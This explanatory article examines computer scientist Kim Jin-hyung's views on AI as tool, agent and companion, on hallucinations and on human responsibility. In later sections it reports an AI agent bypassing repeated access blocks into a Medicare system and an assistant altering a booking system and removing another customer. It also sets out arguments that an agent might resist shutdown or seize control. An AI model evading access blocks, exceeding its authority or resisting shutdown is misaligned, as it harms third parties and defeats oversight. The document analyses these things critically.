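# Kim Jin-hyung on AI risk, superintelligence and AI as a tool

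## Kim Jin-hyung's career and the extinction warnings of 2023

Kim Jin-hyung (김진형, born 27 March 1949) is a South Korean computer scientist and an emeritus professor at KAIST, the country's leading university of science and technology. Kim belongs to the generation that began artificial intelligence research in South Korea in the 1980s, and later worked in government software policy and ran a college. In lectures, Kim presents AI primarily as a tool, though one that may become an agent and eventually a companion. In 2023, several prominent AI researchers publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Kim approaches the subject as a teacher and policy adviser, and talks far more about chatbots that invent facts and whether a university degree is still worth having than about human extinction.

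### Career

The fullest account of Kim's career is a short biography in Kim's own lecture of March 2026, *AGI시대의 도래, 대학교육의 역할을 다시 묻는다* ("The arrival of the AGI era: asking again what universities are for") (Kim, 2026). Kim used the biography to show how much a little information helps a chatbot. Kim first asked GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, to write an acrostic on the three syllables of Kim's name without any background. The poem was about clouds, high mountains and a Kim who writes verse. Kim then pasted in the biography, and the next poem followed the syllables and was about a professor and the future of AI.

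According to that biography, Kim started in 1973 as a software developer at KIST, a government research institute in Seoul. Kim then earned a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles, under Judea Pearl, the pioneer of Bayesian networks (diagrams that let a computer reason with probabilities). After doing AI research at the Hughes laboratories in the United States, Kim joined KAIST in 1985 and ran its artificial intelligence laboratory until 2014. About 100 master's and doctoral students trained there. In 1985 Kim also led the founding of the AI research group within South Korea's society of information scientists and became the group's first chair. Much of the early Korean work aimed to get computers to handle the Korean language and its alphabet, Hangul, and the biography gives Kim part of the credit for that direction.

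In April 2019, Kim signed a set of slides titled *인공지능 시대에 대응하는 소프트웨어정책연구소의 역할* ("The role of the Software Policy and Research Institute in the age of AI") as head of the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and former head of the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi), which studies software policy for the government. *새로운 패러다임의 변화에 선제적으로 대응하길* ("Getting ahead of the paradigm shift"), an interview in SPRi's magazine from 2022 or later, introduces Kim as SPRi's first director and as president of Incheon JEI University.

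Kim told the magazine that SPRi was created because officials who made software policy did not understand what they were regulating and needed a research body to support them. The government disliked the idea of new institutes and agreed only to an annex of an existing agency, which Kim still regrets. As director, Kim promoted the slogan of a "software-centred society", which the country's president helped to proclaim at a ceremony, and planned a programme under which universities teach basic computing and coding to students of every subject. In the 2019 slides, Kim counted this programme and compulsory software classes in schools as the country's most successful IT policies. In the interview, however, Kim said that the school classes had begun but were not working properly, and wished for a law that would have pushed them harder.

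Kim had urged students to found software companies, and in the SPRi interview speaks with some bitterness about those who were ruined and left the industry because people pirated their programs and public bodies bought them on bad terms. Students who went into games and internet portals escaped the worst of this, and Kim watched with satisfaction as Naver, Kakao, Nexon and NC grew into large companies.

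Kim's opinion carries weight in South Korea because Kim trained a sizeable group of the country's first AI specialists and then helped shape how the state teaches and buys software. Kim's research on Bayesian networks, neural networks and pattern recognition is good preparation for explaining how present systems work, but the biography lists no research on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced systems under control. Kim is not inclined to hype, either. When a foreign institute ranked South Korea fifth in the world in AI for 2021, Kim suspected that it had overrated the country, but admitted to being pleased.

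### Terms

In 2019 Kim gave a deliberately plain definition of AI as the automation of decisions by algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures that a computer carries out. Kim added that words such as "understanding" and "reasoning" personify what the computer does.

The argument over AI risk is mostly about systems more powerful than the ones Kim was then describing. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. *Superintelligence* is AI far more able than people in nearly every field. The two have no sharp border, and Kim puts both in the last of three stages of development. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived it, but a terrible war from which humanity recovered would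 not.

A *large language model* is a neural network that learns from text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are based on these models. Much of the debate depends on what the models are, and the March 2026 lecture covers how they work in some detail.

The model first turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words that turn up in similar company get similar vectors. Kim gives the example of a sentence about a red AA that has ripened on a tree and tastes delicious: the reader has never met an "AA" but can tell from the neighbouring words that it must be something like an apple. The model adds information about word order, and then a mechanism called attention works out how the words in the passage bear on one another. Many layers of the same kind refine the result. At the end the model gives every word in its vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries, a score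 for how well it would fit next. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If word *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and starts again. By Kim's figures it can take account of 128,000 words, or about 400 pages, as it does so.

No step in this loop checks whether the sentence is true. Yet in the same lecture, Kim credits the models with a capacity for reasoning that goes beyond simple prediction. Kim also describes abilities that nobody programmed, which appear suddenly as a model grows and are hard to foresee.

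### The two statements of 2023

OpenAI's release of the large language model GPT-4 in March 2023 set off the first of the public warnings. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter. The Korean blogger Banjubu (2023) had summarised it by 30 March in *'거대한 AI 실험을 멈춰라'* ("Stop the giant AI experiments"). The signatories, who included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They said the laboratories had entered an out-of-control race to build ever stronger digital minds that nobody, including their makers, could predict or reliably control.

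The demand was narrower than many accounts of it suggested. In a newspaper column for Korean readers that April, *Keeping AI from morphing into a Frankenstein*, the Cambridge historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang described the letter as a call to halt the development of AI beyond the level of GPT-4 while people reviewed the social and ethical implications. Strictly, the demand concerned only the training of more powerful models, so companies could have kept their existing chatbots running and most AI research could have continued.

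Chang reports that the letter has more than 1,000 signatures, including Elon Musk's, and takes seriously the suspicion that a businessman with his own AI interests might want a pause to hold back competitors, much as nuclear powers try to stop other countries from getting the bomb. But Chang thinks the case for a pause should be judged independently of Musk, and sees a precedent in the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed to voluntarily refrain from some genetic engineering work. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 to draw up principles for AI, which the letter cites near its beginning. Chang concedes that the biologists did not get all they wanted, but says they had some influence on what followed.

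In the column, Chang argues that a skilled worker can do a great deal with a simple tool because the worker understands it thoroughly. But the people who built the AI program AlphaGo, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, could never have beaten Lee themselves and did not know exactly how their program had become so good. Chang concludes that something its own inventor does not understand is not a "simple technology" and may become uncontrollable.

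Anyone who calls AI a tool, as Kim does, needs to answer this argument. Kim, who has told students that the abilities of large models are hard to predict, could accept the premise and still question the conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anybody explained how it works, and they controlled its use well enough by observing its effects. That sort of control depends on mistakes small enough to learn from. The signatories feared that mistakes with sufficiently powerful AI might be too large for that, and the aspirin example doesn't address this fear.

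Geoffrey Hinton, whose research had done much to make modern neural networks possible, announced his well-publicised resignation from Google in early May 2023, between the first statement and the second. He was 75 and gave his age as one reason. As Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he had also changed his mind about the relationship between people and digital intelligence, and thought it was time to confront existential dangers.

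The second statement came at the end of that month from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation. Its single sentence, which the Asia School of Business reprinted in *AI vs Education*, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war.

The two statements, often mentioned together, call for different things. The March letter calls on laboratories to pause for at least six months, and a reader could check whether it had failed by looking at what the laboratories did over the next six months. The sentence from May sets a priority without specifying who should do what, and it gives no probability or date. A person could agree with it and still think a pause useless or even harmful, or could support a pause because of disinformation or lost jobs and think extinction far-fetched. Even a signature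 on one statement would therefore be a poor guide to a person's opinion of the other.

### The March 2026 lecture as evidence

Kim gave the lecture almost three years after these warnings. It is the best source for what Kim now thinks about AI because it is recent and first-hand, and KAIST hosts the slides. Its subject, however, is university education. Close to half of the 68 slides explain generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video), and earlier slides show how AI is already used in banks, hospitals and war. Only the last dozen or so discuss universities, and three of those are about energy and traffic. AGI is in the title because Kim wants to know what students should learn once machines supply the answers. Kim's answer is that people must learn to frame questions, to judge and to take responsibility.

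Slides are also awkward evidence because they preserve a talk's headings but not what the speaker said about them. On one slide, for instance, Kim asks whether a chatbot's inventions might be a facet of its creativity, but the slide doesn't include an answer. He may have gone on to defend the idea or reject it.

Kim used AI to prepare the lecture and is open about it. Gemini, Google's chatbot, is credited for the closing image and on the slide that compares how often different chatbots make things up. For an account of how Google cut the energy it spends on cooling data centres by 40 percent, Kim cites a conversation with Perplexity, an AI search service, along with a page by Google's DeepMind laboratory. Kim also prints ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to the question of whether a model relies on its training or its search results when the two conflict, and the answers differ slightly. A striking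 phrase in the lecture may therefore be AI-generated wording that Kim kept. Ideas that recur across several slides, or that Kim had already put forward in earlier years, are safer to rely on.

The lecture does not mention human extinction or the two statements of 2023. This is weak evidence of the speaker's views on them, since a talk on the future of the degree has no special reason to cover extinction. The speaker may have been indifferent to the warnings, disagreed with them or wanted to keep to the subject.

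Kim seems to have known before 2023 that some AI researchers were concerned about long-run harm. In April 2019 Kim presented slides summarizing a survey of about 350 AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Kim's summary gives a 20 percent chance that AI will be very good for humanity in the long run, 25 percent that it will be good, 10 percent that it will be harmful and 5 percent that it will be very harmful. The survey gave human extinction as an example of the worst outcome, but Kim's slide does not mention this. The same slide includes a forecast that AI would not take over the work of AI researchers until 2103, though seven years after the presentation Kim was lecturing on the arrival of the AGI era.

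Kim's 2019 slides do mention extinction, quoting the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that those who board the train of progress will acquire divine powers while those left behind will die out. The slide is about joining human brains to computers and editing human biology, so the danger comes from other people, those with access to these technologies.

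## Kim's three stages of AI, from tool to superintelligence

Kim sets out the three stages on a slide near the start of the March 2026 lecture, under the heading "from tool to companion". For each stage, Kim describes the AI in a line, names what it revolutionises and lists what people will need to cope. The slide has no dates and no test for when one stage gives way to the next, so nobody could check the scheme as a forecast, and it is fair that Kim calls it a scenario.

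### Tool, agent and companion

In this scheme, a tool is a "super assistant" that carries out a particular task on a person's instruction. It changes the speed of work. People need to be literate in AI and able to fit it into their existing work, and Kim expects them to compete over who handles the tool best. An earlier slide gives the example of COIN, a program JPMorgan had in 2017 that read loan contracts. Kim credits it with replacing 360,000 hours of expert labour, but it could do nothing else. A lawyer with a large language model can now find the harmful clauses in a contract by typing a request, without any programming, though somebody has to check the answer because the model works by probability. Both systems act only on request and leave a person to decide what to do with the result.

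An agent receives a goal, then plans and carries out the steps itself. Kim's Korean word for it, *daeriin*, means a deputy or proxy. Agents change the structure of work because a person can hand over a whole job to an agent, whereas a tool only speeds up parts of it. Kim sums this up as humans managing and AI executing. Someone then has to decide how much authority the AI should have, which Kim discusses under governance and trust.

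Kim's example of an agent's job is a request to analyse the results of "company A" and write a report. The agent searches the web, collects data, analyses the files and drafts the report without help. Kim doesn't work the example through for a tool, but an analyst with a chatbot would find the accounts, paste them in, ask for a table of revenue, notice that one quarter looked odd, look up the reason and ask for a paragraph about it. The chatbot would make each step quicker, but the analyst would choose the steps and see every result before taking the next one. With an agent, the analyst sees only the request and the draft, unless the agent also shows its working. The agent saves the analyst time, but the analyst has fewer chances to catch a mistake, such as a figure taken from the wrong year, before it ends up in the finished report.

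At this point, Kim's question about authority becomes a practical one about whether the agent may open confidential files, pay for a market survey, or send the draft to a client.

The other agents in the lecture do longer jobs. Devin, which its makers presented as an AI software engineer, analyses what a customer wants, writes the code, then tests and corrects it. Google's AI "co-scientist" takes a research goal, searches the literature and proposes hypotheses and experiments. Kim also describes Google's Project Genie, which generates virtual worlds that simulate gravity and collisions, as a safe place to train AI that will later act in the physical world.

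The companion stage includes both AGI and superintelligence. Society's values change at this stage, which Kim describes as the end of labour and the beginning of a new human civilisation. People will have to redefine what is distinctively human, and Kim suggests creativity, empathy and ethical responsibility.

"Companion" suits AGI fairly well, since it implies a rough equal, but it suits superintelligence much less well. A superintelligent system might be a companion to people in the way a dog owner is a companion to the dog, an arrangement that can be happy but that the dog doesn't control. The word also assumes that the relationship will be friendly, which is what the argument over superintelligence is about.

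The other difficulty is that Kim discusses how much authority AI should have only at the agent stage. At the companion stage he turns to human values, although it should be even harder to decide what a system may do when it outperforms its manager. The text of the slides doesn't warn that people might lose control of AI. Because the lecture is about education, this omission doesn't mean Kim denies the risk, but his scheme doesn't include the possibility that the companion stage goes badly.

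### How far the word "tool" stretches

On the second slide of the lecture, Kim contrasts the superhuman machines of science fiction with today's AI, which he describes as a tool already beside us and a "lever of intelligence" for extending human potential. The comparison implies that AI has no purposes of its own and multiplies the abilities of its user.

Kim qualifies this elsewhere in the slides. The slide just before the three stages describes AI growing into AGI and changing from a tool into a "thinking partner". Ten slides after the stages, Kim describes the agent as a colleague that thinks and acts autonomously and is becoming a partner in decisions. Kim writes that even in war, AI is now more than an auxiliary tool. But Kim still calls AI a tool at the end of the advice on writing prompts, telling the audience that success with AI depends on how wisely they use the tool. Then, in the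 part on engineering education, Kim urges universities to treat AI as a learning partner rather than a mere tool.

This is partly inconsistent, but Kim seems to use "tool" both to describe a system and to advise the person using it. The description fits a chatbot that answers and waits, but it fits an agent poorly. The advice is that people remain answerable for what they do with AI. That can hold for agents too, much as an employer answers for what employees do at work. It would be a mistake to conclude from this advice that people will be in charge of AI because they ought to be. Kim does not argue this way, though a listener who heard only the word "tool" easily might.

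### Emergent abilities

Large models can develop abilities that nobody programmed and that are hard to predict, which researchers call emergent. Kim compares the appearance of these abilities to a phase transition, such as steadily cooling water suddenly freezing, and borrows the physicist Philip Anderson's phrase "More is different".

The lecture includes several of Kim's own experiments with chatbots. In one, Kim invented a function called abc and gave the chatbot only examples: abc(12345) is 15, abc(34) is 7, abc(345) is 12. At first the chatbot replied that it lacked context. After two more examples, it correctly proposed 25 for abc(34567), the sum of the digits. Kim then tried a second function, bcd, whose values were always one lower than abc's. The chatbot stated that the rule was to add the digits and subtract one, and calculated that bcd(3456) is 17.

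In another example, Kim asked GPT-4 for the total number of tennis balls after starting with two and buying two cans. GPT-4 responded that the answer depended on how many balls were in each can, assumed the usual three and calculated a total of eight. When told that these cans held four, it corrected the total to ten. Kim says this kind of step-by-step reasoning usually appears in models with more than about 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

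Kim's explanation is that a model past some threshold of size and data has learned logical structure and how cause and effect work in the world. The examples don't establish this, because they show that a model can pick up a rule from a few cases and apply it to a new one, but not how it does so.

Part of the suddenness can come from the way people mark the test. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the examiner gives credit only for a correct final answer. If the steps are independent, the model succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰. At *p* = 0.5 that is about 0.1 percent, at 0.9 it is 35 percent and at 0.99 it is 90 percent. The model improves smoothly at each step, but its score goes from almost zero to excellent. An examiner who marked the individual steps would have seen the ability developing. However, this works only for abilities that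 somebody has thought to test, and surprising abilities are often ones that nobody thought to test.

None of this by itself undermines the idea of a tool under human control. A company can examine a finished model before releasing it, and most of the abilities on Kim's list are welcome, such as translating, writing code and imitating an author's style. Kim traces translating and writing code to examples in the training data, which makes them less mysterious. But the list also includes a tendency to produce biased views and spread false information. Testing the finished model can deal with such problems as long as someone looks for the right ability and the model behaves in the test as it will later.

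When these conditions fail, a chatbot usually gives a bad answer, but an agent that can open files and spend money may take a bad action, and possibly a long series of them before anybody notices. Unpredictable abilities therefore matter more as AI moves from tool to agent. Kim describes the autonomy of agents and the unpredictability of large models within ten slides of each other, but treats them as separate topics.

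### Whether AI could take control

Yoshua Bengio, who signed the March 2023 letter, warned at Korea University in November 2024 that AI might acquire an instinct for self-preservation unless people change how they design it, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI 4 Great Kings' Professor Bengio*. He said that turning off the computer is enough for now, but that a more advanced system might try to hack the computer it runs on and take control.

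In a May 2024 BBC interview, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would come to set its own subgoals and said that an intelligence beyond biological intelligence could threaten humanity with extinction, according to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Daebu' Hinton*. He also sees a 50 percent chance that AI surpassing humans will seize control, according to the headline of the same newspaper's *AI New Year Interview* with him. This figure can only be a personal judgement because there are no past cases to count, and AI seizing control would not necessarily mean human extinction.

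Kim's company report illustrates the reasoning about subgoals. An agent whose goal is to finish the report needs the accounts, so getting access to them becomes a subgoal. Wider access would help with the next report as well. If somebody is about to switch the agent off halfway through, a plan that prevents this is better, judged only by whether the report gets finished. The agent needn't be afraid for this to hold, just as a chess program needs no affection for its queen to defend it, because losing the queen makes it harder to win.

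Jerry Kaplan, an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who has taught at Stanford, replies that machines taking control is science fiction. On this view, a machine that performs more and more human tasks is still doing what people built it to do, and its increasing skill is not evidence that it is becoming ambitious. The reply is effective against the claim that machines would have a survival "instinct", since animals have that instinct because their ancestors survived, and language models have no such ancestry. It is less effective against the argument from subgoals, which requires only that a machine have a goal and some competence at planning.

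Kaplan's side has a better answer: engineers decide what an agent may touch, and a company has every reason to repair a product that resists its owner. An agent without access to its own off switch cannot interfere with it. Bengio might accept much of this, since his warning was about what happens if design does not change. The remaining disagreement is about whether engineers would discover the fault in time, and whether the limits they set would hold against a system more capable than themselves. Both are very probable in the case of the company report, but nobody knows whether either would happen with superintelligence. People are comfortable with ordinary software because it is less clever than its programmers.

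Kim states several premises of the argument for worrying about AI but does not draw its conclusion. Kim says that agents plan their own steps towards a goal, that large models develop abilities that are hard to foresee, and that superintelligence is the final stage of AI. Kim also asks how much authority an agent should have, and any practical answer to Bengio would have to start with that question. But the slides do not cover self-preservation, resistance to being switched off or seizing control, and they do not include Kaplan's reply. Kim does mention science fiction, but to say that AI has moved out of it and into daily life.

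### From AlphaGo to 2026

Kim was already explaining AI to the public in March 2016, the month AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Kim's lecture slides from that month, which SPRi hosts, cover what machine learning can and cannot do. In them, Kim borrowed a maxim from Lee Kwan-soo of Dongguk University that results are often revolutionary but evolution is always gradual. Kim presented AlphaGo, which looked like a revolution, as the product of seventy years of slow progress.

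Kim was much more excited about where the progress was going in two columns he wrote that spring, published together in SPRi's *Monthly Software Oriented Society* (2016). He wrote that machines would do the work, and the forty-hour week could fall to ten hours or even five. People would have time for the arts, space exploration and problems such as climate change, and would live in good health to 150. He saw distribution as the obstacle, because companies would invest in cheap, reliable AI and hire fewer people, until society split into a tiny group with high incomes and a large majority with low ones, in a ratio of 1 to 99 or worse.

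Kim thought the split was unavoidable but not necessarily a problem. Kim argued that society would need a sensible system of distribution and democratic ways of deciding on it, but that welfare that outpaced productivity would be destructive, as the collapse of communism had shown. Kim was also encouraged by rich donors, especially Mark Zuckerberg, who had promised 99 percent of his fortune to good causes. Relying on donors is the weakest part of the columns because it would leave the 99 dependent on the kindness of the 1, and Kim admits in the second column that poor countries would have to wait for the mercy of rich ones. Asia Business Daily reported that Hinton, who also expects AI to raise productivity and enrich those who are already powerful, told the BBC that governments would need to provide a basic income.

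The "end of labour" in the 2026 lecture is therefore a shorter form of an old idea of Kim's. In the intervening interview with SPRi's magazine, from 2022 or later, Kim called AI a tool for automation that destroys jobs very quickly but also creates many new ones. Judging by history, Kim said, the new jobs will be nobler and better paid. That sounds milder than an end to labour, but Kim was advising students on their careers, and in the lecture Kim used the phrase for a stage that has not arrived. The slide on the three stages leaves out the question of who gets the money, which was prominent in 2016.

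Kim's estimate of what AI can do has risen. In the 2019 slides hosted by SPRi, he said that AI was already here, with driverless taxis and delivery vehicles among his examples. By 2026 he was saying that language models could grasp the logic and intention in a sentence, form hypotheses, test them and back out of dead ends. He described AI's evolution as gradual in 2016, but has since shifted his emphasis to abilities that appear suddenly. The two ideas are compatible, since one concerns the history of a technology and the other what happens as a model grows.

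In the 2026 lecture, Kim gives some of the evidence behind the change. He put the same question to a chatbot in May 2023, February 2025 and February 2026 and got different answers, which he attributes to the models generating text by probability. He also compares a simple calculation from May 2023 with one from February 2026, and writes in the heading that chatbots *used to* waver even on easy sums. So he treats the unreliable arithmetic as a fault of early models, and the variation in answers as part of how chatbots work. He also notes that AI models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

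There is much less evidence of Kim's views on danger. In the first of the 2016 columns, Kim mentions that OpenAI, then a new non-profit, began its work out of concern that AI research behind closed doors might produce technology harmful to humanity. Kim reports this concern without endorsing it, then hopes that Korean companies and researchers will join in the open development of AI. The discussion is about secrecy and sharing, with little about whether an AI might escape control, so comparing it with the 2026 slides cannot establish that Kim's view of that danger changed.

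A higher opinion of AI's abilities does not determine whether someone becomes more worried about its risks. Bengio did become more worried. According to a Korean university laboratory's summary of his 2025 keynote, he was at first excited by the GPT models, then began to think about what such fast progress would mean for democracy and for the lives of his children and grandchildren, and turned to safety research. Kim watched the same models improve, and their progress led him to ask at KAIST in 2026 what a university should teach.

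## The harms Kim stresses and who answers for them

A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. Kim discusses hallucinations at greater length in the March 2026 lecture than any other harm. In one of his examples, Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, produced a profile of him in May 2023. It described him as a pioneer of Korean AI who had taught many of the country's researchers, then falsely added that he had died in December 2022. Colleagues would have spotted the mistake at once, but a student looking him up for an essay might well have believed it, because the rest of the profile was true.

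The lecture also gives more damaging examples. A language model from Meta cited nonexistent papers, and the citations were so plausible that Kim warns they could spread into other papers. An AI invented legal citations that reached a court through Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former personal lawyer. In a test that Kim dates to September 2023, ChatGPT made factual errors in 12 of 20 medical answers and fabricated 41 of its 59 references (69 percent). Kim compares such a chatbot to a knowledgeable intern who sometimes lies to please you.

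### Why chatbots make things up

Kim traces the problem to how the models work. A model has to compress a vast amount of text into a limited number of parameters, so it keeps patterns and relationships but loses many individual facts. The text also contains errors and gaps. And because the model must always choose a next word, it produces an answer even when it has no basis for one. Bard's mistake would fit this explanation, since biographies of distinguished professors born in the 1940s often include a date of death, and a model that has learned the pattern may supply one.

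A conversation that Kim presents shows that ChatGPT has no check on truth. A user asks it whether 3.9 or 3.11 is larger, and it picks 3.11. It then writes a correct Python function for comparing two numbers. When the user tells it to run the function, it reports that the result is 3.9, calls this unexpected, and sticks to 3.11. Yet it correctly answers that 0.9 is larger than 0.11.

Kim concludes that nobody can reduce hallucination to zero, and that people should manage it as a property of the system. The softmax formula supports the first claim in a narrow sense. The exponential of any score is positive, so every word in the vocabulary, including the wrong ones, has some chance of coming next. But this would also be true of a model that made one error in a trillion answers, a rate too low to worry about, so users need to know how often a model hallucinates on their task.

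### Remedies and error rates

Kim's first remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches for relevant documents, such as a company's own files, and writes its answer from them. Kim says this cuts hallucinations by 73 to 86 percent, so a chatbot that got 20 answers in 100 wrong would still get about three to five wrong.

Models can also check one another, preferably ones trained on different data. If two models each independently miss an error one time in ten, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. But models that have learned from the same false web page will probably miss the same error. A single model can do something similar by drafting, checking and correcting an answer in separate steps.

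Kim's last suggestion is to lower the *temperature*, a number *T* that divides every score in the softmax formula, so that exp(*z*ᵢ) becomes exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). Suppose the model is choosing between two words with scores of 2 and 1. It picks the higher-scoring word 73 percent of the time at *T* = 1 and more than 99 percent of the time at *T* = 0.2. Lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent, but makes it more truthful only if the right word has the higher score. If Bard gave its highest score to the words that announced Kim's death, a low temperature would have made it repeat that error almost every time.

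Kim's slide of error rates for 2026 mostly shows that the rates vary greatly with the test. When models summarised articles, they added something that was not in the original about 10 percent of the time. When *Columbia Journalism Review* tested whether chatbots cite news stories correctly, error rates ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok-3. Kim notes that even the best of them could attach a real newspaper's name and web address to invented content. Perplexity looks things up and still had a high error rate, so search evidently does not solve the problem.

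In a test of 6,000 questions on 42 subjects, Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model but had a hallucination rate of 88 percent. The rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and it measures how often the model makes up an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. At that rate, a model that answered 50 of 100 questions correctly would give wrong answers to 44.

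These numbers may be unreliable. Kim used Gemini, the chatbot with the 88 percent rate, to get them from a compilation on the website Suprmind. The slide also gives Claude 4.1 a rate of zero, just before Kim says that zero is impossible. A model can get close to zero by declining to answer whenever it is unsure, but a perfect record over thousands of questions looks more like a mistake in the reported figure. The slide also mixes model generations, with Grok-3 in one test and Grok 4 in another, and all the models are now old.

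### Trust, bias and the people who train chatbots

Kim warns that chatbots write so naturally and confidently that they easily mislead people. He adds that models use 34 percent more confident language when they are wrong, but he cites only "MIT, 2025", which gives readers little to check. His warning about "deep research" tools, agents that gather sources and write long reports, is more useful. He expects these tools to help officials make policy faster, but tells the audience to check the reports even when they cite sources, because the final responsibility lies with the human decision-maker.

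The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, includes a report by the consultancy Deloitte that apparently cited non-existent works and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte acknowledged limited use of generative AI, issued a corrected version and refunded part of the fee. Nobody had checked the report properly, but Deloitte had put its name to it, so the client knew who was responsible.

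Kim traces bias to the training data and gives it much less space. The advice to check each answer doesn't help much with bias. Suppose a chatbot that drafts job references calls men brilliant and women diligent a little too often. Every reference reads well, and the slant shows only when somebody compares thousands of them. The company that runs the chatbot can make that comparison, unlike a manager who needs only two references.

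Companies use a lot of human labour to correct faults like these. According to Kim, people first write sample answers, about 100,000 of them in Meta's case. Others rank answers the model produced, about a million at Meta. The company then trains a second model to predict the rankings and adjusts the chatbot until it scores well by those predictions. Kim calls this teaching by hand, stitch by stitch, and notes that OpenAI used workers in Kenya who earned two dollars an hour in poor conditions.

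He doesn't pursue the point, but it complicates the idea that responsibility lies with the user, who cannot know who made the chatbot polite or what they earned. The rankings may also contribute to hallucination. If the people doing the ranking prefer a confident answer to an honest "I don't know", they train the model to act like Kim's eager intern.

Kim spends more time on how AI affects learning. Students paste AI-written essays and code into their assignments while professors increasingly rely on AI for marking and feedback, so a degree no longer proves much about its holder. The lecture cites the Wharton business school, which requires students to use AI and grades them on designing prompts and catching hallucinations. But catching a hallucination usually takes some knowledge of the subject, and a student who let a chatbot do the first year's work will struggle to find its mistakes in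 the second. Kim wants universities to give up memorisation but keep conceptual understanding, and to grade how students reason. If they fail, fewer people will be able to do the checking that Kim relies on.

### AI in war

Kim's slide on war covers Iran in February 2026, weeks before the lecture. In Kim's account, Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The US government declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred federal agencies from using its products, although there were reports that Claude had been used in the fighting for battle management and real-time targeting. OpenAI had deleted the ban on military use from its terms, and Kim says its models are now on a US defence platform with three million users.

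Kim presents this as a clash between ethics and security, but he reports that OpenAI's terms also rule out mass surveillance and killing without human control. The companies may therefore have disagreed less about the limits than about who should set and enforce them.

A rule that a human must decide does little good if the human has no time to think. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects human judgement to become a bottleneck once weapons operate at machine speed, which will create pressure to remove people from the decision altogether. Dongwon Kim (2025) reports in *AI Expert Professor Toby Walsh* that Walsh fears a "flash war" in which opposing algorithms set each other off, much as trading programs can crash a stock market within minutes. Walsh wants an international ban on autonomous weapons like the one on chemical weapons. He once announced a boycott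 of KAIST, Kim Jin-hyung's university, over an AI centre it had set up with the defence company Hanwha Systems. Kim Jin-hyung's slide describes AI as a core asset in planning and carrying out operations, but doesn't propose a ban.

### The argument on responsibility

Kim argues across several slides that a chatbot generates probable sentences and cannot judge whether they are true or morally right. This means AI can present options but cannot decide, so a person has to check the result, make the decision and answer for it.

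Kim credits recent models with testing their own hypotheses, so even for him it is too strong to claim that a chatbot cannot judge. He also reports that GPT-5 beat human experts on a set of medical questions in August 2025, though the experts were not yet licensed. If people must answer for AI because it is unreliable, their responsibility shrinks as it improves, and a doctor who overrules a more accurate model may do harm. A stronger reason for keeping a person responsible is that a model has nothing to lose. A doctor who signs a diagnosis can lose a licence or be sued, however accurate the model becomes.

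The claim that AI does not decide is harder to defend. The agent that reports on company A has already made many decisions before anyone sees its draft, and Kim even says that people should gradually withdraw from carrying out tasks. The claim that AI does not decide is false as a description of agents. It makes more sense as a rule that people should keep the important decisions for themselves. Kim partly expresses this rule by saying that people must decide how much authority to delegate and learn to verify the results.

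But verification takes time. By Kim's figures, JPMorgan's contract program handles 12,000 items a second. A lawyer who gave each item one minute would need 200 hours to check one second's output. The bank can check a sample, or only the contracts the program marks as doubtful, but then it accepts most of the results unread. Somebody at the bank can still answer for those unread results in the sense of paying for mistakes.

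### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks and entered non-public areas of a statistics service, according to the AI Incident Database. The service belongs to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Officials were not aware of it accessing any personal data. Still, Medicare manages data on more than 27 million people, and the news caused widespread shock, according to VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026).

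The public learned of the breach only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*) and said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal what had happened (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the government had delays too.

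Kim's advice to verify the result would not have helped much here. Someone who received a report on medicine spending could have checked every figure and found them all correct, because the fault lay in how the agent got them. The method was also the problem in a smaller case that summer. In an August notice, ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The user got the classes but had never explicitly approved the method.

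Kim's question about how much authority to delegate fits this case better. People chose to give an agent a research task, internet access and the means to keep trying when a website blocked it, even if nobody chose the break-in. Those choices are a reasonable basis for holding somebody responsible. In many countries, a firm that blasts rock has to pay for the neighbours' broken windows even though nobody meant to break them. Criminal punishment is more difficult, because hacking laws generally require a person who meant to get in and knew it was forbidden.

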